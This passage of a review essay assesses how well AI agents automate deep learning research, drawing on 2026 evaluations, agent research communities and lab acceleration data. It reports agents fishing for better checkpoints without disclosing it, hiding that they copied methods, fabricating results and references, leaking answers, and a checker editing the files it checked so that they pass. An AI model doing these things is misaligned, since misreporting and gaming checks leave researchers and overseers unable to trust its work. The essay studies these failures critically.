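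On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of a model with eight billion weights to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the model got no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

### Results of InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did on this task. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at the price assumed earlier.

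On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements. For scale, 15% of the 7.6-point gain in programming would be 1.1 points. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what Anthropic's models could do.

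Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If repeated runs typically vary by 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeats. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods were based on.

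Sol did the opposite on the TabPFN question, reporting a negative result. The two tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that InnovationEval had a score to beat. If so, scoring deep learning research automatically could make agents' reports less trustworthy.

By the time Epoch AI published its results, newer models were available that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't say so in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

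Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Agents did succeed at engineering in the shadow evaluations, but there they mainly had to get experiments to run. A new training method can run without errors and still fail to help, and the researcher then has to work out whether the idea, the settings or the code is at fault. Fable 5.1 couldn't do this even with a method known to work.

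### Sample size, reviewers and scaffolds

Two papers and one training method are a small sample. Agents that could answer half of such questions well would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. But neither paper came close to succeeding, and Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures in all five of their runs, including two pilots. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a larger test, in which five models all fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures.

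The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were coauthors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the research questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also acknowledge that they are known for the view that runaway self-improving AI is unlikely to come soon. All this could have lowered the grades, but probably not enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection, since the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either.

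A better scaffold might help. One reader of the essay commented that managing a budget and deciding when work is good enough depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report, mentions an expert who thought tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. This is plausible for page limits and unspent money, which a program can easily check, but less so for choosing a fair measure of formality.

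After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold by fixing the failures they had seen. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't address the main problems. More reasoning helped. The pilots ran without extended reasoning, and their literature reviews were shallower and their writing much worse.

### Stronger models since then

Both tests started with models that are no longer the best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds, but don't appear to have published results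 by early December.

Other evaluations suggest that newer models still make similar mistakes. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

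*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of such a mistake from work at Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could propose promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for Epoch AI's employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

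### The question closest to deep learning science

Only the persona problem is close to deep learning science, because a theory of what networks learn should explain how behaviour is stored in the weights and whether separately learned traits can combine. The other two called for a method that works, and an agent could solve them without explaining anything about how networks learn.

Several of Africa's criticisms concerned the kind of judgement that sceptics think agents lack. For example, the agent found that training a model twice towards the same trait changed the weights in similar directions, and it compared those directions with random ones. But the two runs might have resembled each other for reasons unrelated to the trait. Africa also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, to show how much of the similarity came from training in general. The agent's code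 ran correctly without that comparison, so no error message could have revealed the omission.

Africa also thought the agent had missed the point of the original paper. The human team wanted a space of traits that developers could search when designing future personas. The agent mostly described the geometry of the space and found no practical use for it. It had also claimed an advantage over a rival method that steers the network's internal activity instead of changing its weights, but the advantage disappeared when the agent gave the rival method the same training budget. Running that test and accepting the result was good science, but the agent then had little else to report.

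A single research question isn't enough to tell whether agents are better or worse at explaining networks than at building methods. The persona paper got the higher grade, but from a different reviewer. In InnovationEval, agents had an automatic score and still failed to find anything new, so the lack of such a score isn't the only obstacle.

These failures matter less when people choose the questions and the comparisons. The persona agent could run a large set of experiments in days and report results that went against its own claims, which would be useful to a researcher who had designed the study. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from this arrangement, but neither test tried it. A researcher who checked the persona agent's work after the first five hours could have told it to keep exploring and to find a better measure than a list of words.

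## What large groups of agents discover and how reliable it is

In a large group, other agents could provide the criticism that the persona agent lacked, as colleagues and rivals do for human scientists. Two experiments in 2026 put agents into communities where they could read, criticise and build on each other's work.

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues ran *A Society of AI Scientists*, the better documented of the two. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies. The experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People at each laboratory chose the research topics and provided hardware and a budget, but weren't supposed to write code, debug it or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

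In most experiments, the agents trained or examined open language models with up to 14 billion weights, which made much of the work close to deep learning science. The agents posted their studies, with code and data, on a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they set up themselves. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from.

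### How new the findings were

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints (papers posted before formal review) from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts out of 10 without being told who had written them.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus people's |
|---|---|
| Claims no stronger than the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
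| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Rigour therefore seems to depend on how a laboratory organises its agents. The ratings are also not very reliable, because the judges saw only the text. In a separate part of the study, all 21 text-only AI judges tested failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled.

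The other comparison covered continual learning, which means training a network on new tasks without making it forget the old ones. This was the agents' most popular subject. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| Achievement | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
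| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves. When people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

### How much conference selection explains

The comparison was unfair to the agents, because conferences had already rejected most of the papers that competed with the human ones. If a conference accepted 32% of the agents' 125 studies, as ICLR 2025 did with its submissions, it would accept 40. Even if those 40 included all 25 studies that introduced something new, they would make up only 63% of the accepted studies, compared with 90% of the human papers. If the 40 instead included every study that beat the strongest baseline, the figure would be about 34%, compared with 76% of the human papers.

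A stricter conference that accepted only 20% of submissions could in principle raise these figures to 100% and 55%. But real reviewers are far from perfect at picking the best papers, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap in novelty, though probably not all of it. It explains less of the gap in beating baselines. The small difference in novelty between the agents' studies and ordinary preprints also suggests that selection matters a lot.

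Incentives may explain some of the rest. People who want to publish at a major conference have good reason to propose a method that beats a baseline, while the agents got equal credit for negative and positive results. Beating a baseline also matters less in deep learning science than finding or explaining a phenomenon. However, the agents reached only 20% even for new phenomena (the first row of the table).

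Working as a community doesn't seem to have made the agents' research build up over time. Their chains of citations, in which one study leads to the next, were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less, much as Wen and colleagues' undirected team did.

### Misreading null results

Only 22.6% of the society's studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This is partly a good sign, because it suggests that the agents reported failed experiments, which people often leave unpublished. But weak experiments can also produce a low figure. If half of the hypotheses were true and the experiments detected only 45% of the real effects, about 22.5% of the studies would find support, ignoring false positives.

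The agents often mistook a null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, for proof that there was no effect. They did this in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result.

For example, suppose an agent tests whether a new training setting shortens the delay before grokking. It trains five networks with the setting and five without. The average delay is 1,700 steps with the setting and 2,000 without, and in both groups the delays have a standard deviation of 500 steps. The uncertainty in the difference between the averages is

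standard error = 500 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 316 steps

With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the measured difference of 300 steps. The setting could make grokking anywhere from about 430 steps slower to 1,030 steps faster. This range includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes a speedup of 1,000 steps, which would halve the delay. The agent should conclude that its experiment was too small to tell whether the setting helps. If the setting did speed up grokking by 300 steps, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about 13% of the time.

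To show that an effect is negligible, the agent would have to decide how small an effect it can ignore, then run enough networks to rule out anything larger. With 200 networks in each group, the interval would extend only about 100 steps on either side of the measured difference. If that difference were close to zero, the agent could reasonably say that the setting had little effect. The 400 runs would cost about $67 at the price of the earlier grokking sweep, so agents can afford to avoid this mistake in small networks. With larger models, they may not be able to afford enough runs, and may have to report that they don't know whether the effect is negligible.

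Agents in the society also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement that was actually thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests.

### Reviewers with and without the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each.

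Referees that read only the text were poor at telling faulty drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. Only 11 of these 21 objections were right.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and less than two minutes later another agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%,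 and the result was no longer significant.

The text-only referees' criticisms were still a useful starting point. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

Other agents recomputed the main results from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But the inflated 91.7% accuracy would probably have passed this check, because the output files would have contained the leaked answers too.

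Agents also corrected themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all.

### Growing large models from small ones

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a community of about ten thousand agents in which laboratories compete for compute. A few hundred agents are principal investigators, and the rest work in their groups. A person called the mayor announces a research aim and a budget. Each principal investigator can then propose a project or explain why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges score the proposals for method, value and boldness, and the best ones get compute. Sceptical agents can also win grants to replicate or refute other agents' results.

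The mayor asked the agents only to improve the first, most expensive stage of training language models. After reading the literature, the laboratories chose growth, which means training a small model, enlarging it and then training it further, instead of starting the large model from random weights.

Whether growing a small model into a large one saves compute depends partly on how the small model's training is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a large model from scratch takes 100 units of compute, while growing it to the same quality takes 20 units for the small model and 65 for the rest. Growth saves 35% if the small model was already available, but only 15% if its training is included. An early laboratory found a small gain and noted this problem. It also couldn't tell whether the gain came from the small model's weights or from the unusual training schedule that growth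 requires.

An independent laboratory then rebuilt the training pipeline, counted the small model's training as part of the compute used, and found a gain more than twice as large. The grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 17% lower than that of a model trained from scratch. The laboratory estimated that growing the model saved about 30% of the compute needed to reach the same quality from scratch. It trained three models with each method, and the difference between the methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the models trained from scratch.

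The saving may not carry over to large models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 17% fall in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.19. If training from scratch needs 1.43 times as much compute (1/0.7) to reach the same loss, doubling its compute would lower the loss by roughly 0.36. Loss usually falls that steeply only for small models or short training runs.

Other laboratories tested the same claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. A scientific community should handle a surprising result this way, and later rounds built on earlier ones more clearly than in Ahmad and colleagues' society. But a person helped connect the rounds by basing each new call on the laboratories' papers. Asaria and colleagues also haven't tested whether unorganised agents would do as well with the same compute.

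If the result holds, the agents will have found a way to make training cheaper before anyone knows why it works. The unanswered question about weights and schedules is the part that concerns the science of deep learning. The laboratory named an experiment that could answer it, but the mayor originally asked for better training, and an unexplained gain meets that request.

Sharing computers also created a new kind of error. One agent looked through the jobs running on the shared system, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

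### ResearchArena

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents' papers match what the agents did. In their test, ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, including interpretability. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

An AI reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) ICLR papers. But this reviewer was a poor judge of quality, since its averages for those two groups were only 0.25 apart, while human reviewers' averages were 1.52 apart. When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the three agents' average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower.

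Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its files. They found three main failures: fabricated results, experiments too small to support the conclusions, and experiments that departed from the plan. The table counts false references separately from results and settings that didn't match the files.

| Share of papers with the fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
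|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex reported its work honestly, often calling it a pilot study, but planned an average of only 5.7 experiments per paper. Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2, far more than it completed, and sometimes made up the missing results. Claude Code took about three times as long as Kimi Code and had the fewest papers with small or missing experiments.

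None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. More computing power didn't help Codex, which had been running too few experiments because of how it planned them. Its average score on the topics that needed GPUs fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it used eight faster GPUs.

Fabrication looks easier to fix than poor planning. The rates in the table vary up to fifteenfold between agents, so fabrication isn't inevitable. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran on a newer Claude model, reported their results mostly accurately but still designed weak experiments.

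### MechEvalAgent

MechEvalAgent, the agent Bai and colleagues used to evaluate 30 projects, is an automated checker for interpretability research. It checks whether a project's claims fit its plan, code and results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new models, data or tasks. For the last check, an agent reads the project and uses its findings to predict what will happen in a new situation. This is a promising way to test an explanation, because a project shouldn't improve the agent's predictions if the agent learned nothing from it.

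Human experts checked the same projects with the same checklist and found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. In one project, it noticed that disabling a supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The experts had said only that the choice of circuit was poorly justified. However, some of the 51 extra faults may be minor, because the agent often objected to repeated code that the experts thought was acceptable.

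The experts found 20 faults that the agent missed. In one case, a report listed +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across a whole set of tasks, but the number came from a single translation task.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many faults both the agent and the experts missed. The agent found 118 faults, including 77% of the 87 that the experts found. If it found the same share of all faults, there were about 118/0.77 = 153. Together, the agent and the experts found 138, which would leave about 15. The true number is probably higher, because faults that experts miss are likely to be hard for an agent to notice too. For example, both might accept a standard measure, such as effective rank, without checking whether it is valid at the moment of grokking.

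The full system agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but versions that couldn't run the code agreed only about 45% of the time. The full system usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although it had been told not to. It also played down negative evidence, and when told to rerun a whole program, it sometimes ran only parts of it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and added another agent to verify its replications. Tan, who worked on the project, thinks automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too, but says nobody yet knows how to evaluate an automated evaluator.

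### Ignored evidence

Most of these checks assess what an agent produced, but *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reached their conclusions. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, mostly chemistry and materials science. In one task, an agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding chemicals and watching for changes.

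Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked where agents proposed a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence or revised a belief in a sample of their logs. In 68% of the logs, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in 53% it made a claim without testing it. The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of the logs, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

The 68% is the share of logs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. Ignoring evidence doesn't always matter. It was most common (82%) in tasks with a set procedure, where agents often did well, and less common (60%) in tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses. On the hardest versions of two of the hypothesis tasks, even the best agents scored below 60%.

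The study used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all much weaker than the best models now, so its figures are probably a poor guide to how often current agents ignore evidence. But checking agents' logs is still useful, because an agent can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. For example, it might name the right metal after ignoring a test that pointed to a different one. A checker that reads the log could notice this mistake, which a program that scores only answers would miss.

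Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained very little of the difference in performance, and they think developers will have to train models to reason better. That may be true for these tasks, but they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds. The society's first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication, did much better than the others, so organisation may still help with reliability.

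### Can agents take over the checking?

If experts spent 2.2 hours on each of the society's 936 studies, they would need about 2,060 hours. One person could do this in roughly a year, or four or five people could keep up with the agents during the twelve weeks. Thirty-five laboratories could manage this, but if ten thousand agents each produced a study, experts would need more than ten times as many hours.

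Most of that time would go on studies that add little. If one study in five introduces something new, as in continual learning, an expert who checks everything would spend about 11 hours per new idea. Checks by people alone would also miss many faults. Going by the MechEvalAgent figures, experts found 87 of the 138 known faults, or 63%.

Agents can already take over much of the routine checking, such as rerunning code, comparing numbers with output files, looking for leaked answers and testing whether a null result is strong enough to support the claim. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents that reran other researchers' code found two errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that an AI judge with access to a project's files caught more failures than one that made a single judgement without them.

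But agents can check only what researchers give them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 automated research systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Laboratories could fix this with little effort by saving seeds and logs automatically, as Ahmad and colleagues' society did with the output files behind its numbers.

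Using agents as checkers also risks repeating the same mistakes. Many agents in the society ran on related models and had the same blind spots, so agreement between several of them was weaker evidence than it seemed. Checkers from different developers would help. Researchers could also test a checker by planting faults in sound studies, then measuring how many it catches and how often it objects to studies with no planted fault. The journal's 16 faulty drafts and their corrected versions were a small test of this kind. Such tests would only show how well a checker finds the kinds of faults researchers have already thought of.

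Deciding whether an experiment measures the right thing is much harder to automate. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that checks papers against their code, and acknowledges that a paper can pass even if its assumptions or experimental design are wrong. People in Bai and colleagues' study helped most with problems of interpretation and scope. Experts may therefore need to spend less time rerunning experiments and more time on the few results that pass the automatic checks and seem important. Each of these could take far longer than 2.2 hours to check. The reviewers who found the deepest problems with the persona and TabPFN papers had already spent months on the same questions.

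Even perfect checking would not ensure that people understand a result. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that mathematicians are organising to study a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and turn it into one that people can read. The proof exists only as code in the proof checker Lean, which has confirmed it, but nobody understands it yet. Deep learning science could likewise end up with explanations that pass every test but that nobody can follow.

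## How much research at the leading laboratories has sped up

The companies that build the most capable models now publish figures on how their own researchers use agents. These figures are easy to misread because agents can complete more tasks without saving researchers much time, and any time saved may not speed up discovery.

Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agent completes 46% of such tasks. On average, this saves 13.8 hours of work, or 8.8 hours if the researcher spends half an hour checking each attempt. If the project also has to wait two weeks for a training run, the result may arrive on the same day as it would have without the agent.

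### Task completion at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on agents' work inside the company, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

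The basic method comes from a September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Tasks were grouped by how long a person would probably need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method before November.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the figures a better guide to engineering than to science. A repaired script either runs or doesn't, but it may take months to learn whether an agent interpreted an experiment correctly. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents complete 46% of those, but only 20% of the other 40, the overall rate is about 36%. (The split and the 20% are invented.)

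OpenAI acknowledges that the rise since March may also partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. At the success rates above, agents would complete 52% of requests if researchers split them evenly between monitoring runs and writing serving code. If researchers learned to make four monitoring requests for every request to write serving code, agents would complete 68% without having improved.

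Other measures at OpenAI differ widely. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents could match the full team without them, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). That estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is far below the elevenfold increase in agents' working time.

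Agents also do much worse on real work than benchmark trends suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation from benchmark scores. According to the extrapolation, the best models at the start of September should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. From the companies' data, Naam estimates that the models reached that success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. One objection Naam discusses is that some of the failures may be on requests that nobody could complete.

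Agents contribute least to choosing what to study. In September, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text. The amount of text understates the importance of planning, because deciding to start a project takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. Still, OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

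Agents may be starting to contribute research ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgement.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But it couldn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

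A change in training, rather than help from agents, could plausibly explain Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a similar acceleration in April 2024, when the growth rate of the best score on its capabilities index nearly doubled. This was about when reasoning models appeared, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration that year happened mainly at OpenAI. It was about the same size as Anthropic's, and agents were too weak to have caused it, so nostalgebraist asks why the same change in training, arriving later, shouldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration too.

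The timing gives this explanation some support. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, months after the acceleration began, and 26% in August. However, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, so Claude could have saved researchers a lot of time while leading almost none of the work.

METR saw evidence that outsiders can't see, so its judgement deserves some weight. Future data may help settle the question, because a switch to large-scale reinforcement learning should raise the rate of progress once, while agents should keep raising it as they improve.

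### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

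In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true, because agents can make a major contribution without raising the overall pace. Suppose a laboratory's index rose by 10 points last year, all through people's work. This year the easiest ideas have run out, and the index rises by 10 again only because agents add 4 points to people's 6. The October finding compares the present with the past, while Kavukcuoglu's remark may compare the present with what would have happened without AI.

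The October finding is also consistent with a modest speed-up. A laboratory releases only a few major models a year, so a change of 10% or 20% might not show up in its index. And agents may have been helping more by late November than during the period the October report covered.

Even so, the two accounts are somewhat hard to reconcile. If AI had been a major factor by October, the company would probably have mentioned it when explaining why Argon beat the trend. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, whereas an executive's remark in an interview can't show how large the contribution was.

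### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens.

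In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this record for OpenAI's models and argued that companies should use the measure in shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The table's last column converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

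| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, since different ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

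This change is striking because scaling laws predict that the fall in loss would have slowed if compute had grown steadily and nothing else had changed.

### Other reasons for the faster fall

Automated research is only one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks public information largely explains the change. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research. The company could then apply the ideas it had accumulated and quickly use the extra compute it had acquired over that time. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but treats it as the default unless a better one is found.

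A delayed scale-up could cause a large drop in loss. Suppose that tenfold more compute lowers the loss by 0.1, and that a company normally uses four times as much compute each year. After two years without growth, catching up would take 16 times as much compute, which would lower the loss by about 0.12. The loss also fell by about 0.12 from February to November 2026, at a rate of 0.156 a year. The assumptions are invented, so the match is not evidence that this happened, but nobody can rule it out without knowing how much compute each model used. Raschka asked for a version of the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

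The delay before research reaches finished models also makes the earlier trend look slower than it was. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. If the research behind this improvement proceeded at a constant pace but most of it reached finished models only in 2026, the loss would barely move and then drop steeply, as it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had little advantage over it on this measure. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training.

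Some improvements may also have little effect until models get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. Even if people had discovered such a design years ago, a company would see the larger gain only when it resumed scaling.

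Better data is another possible explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than a leading model needs, so the relative contributions of data and recipes may differ at OpenAI. But OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would probably score better even without a better design.

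The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with one that has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, each would hold more text and be harder to predict. An equally good model would then have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide two years of improvement at the old rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement but thinks it possible.

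Agents probably also helped, since OpenAI's researchers credit Codex with ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. But that model came after the acceleration had begun. The loss record alone can't separate the agents' contribution from other causes, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is seven times faster.

### Loss and capabilities

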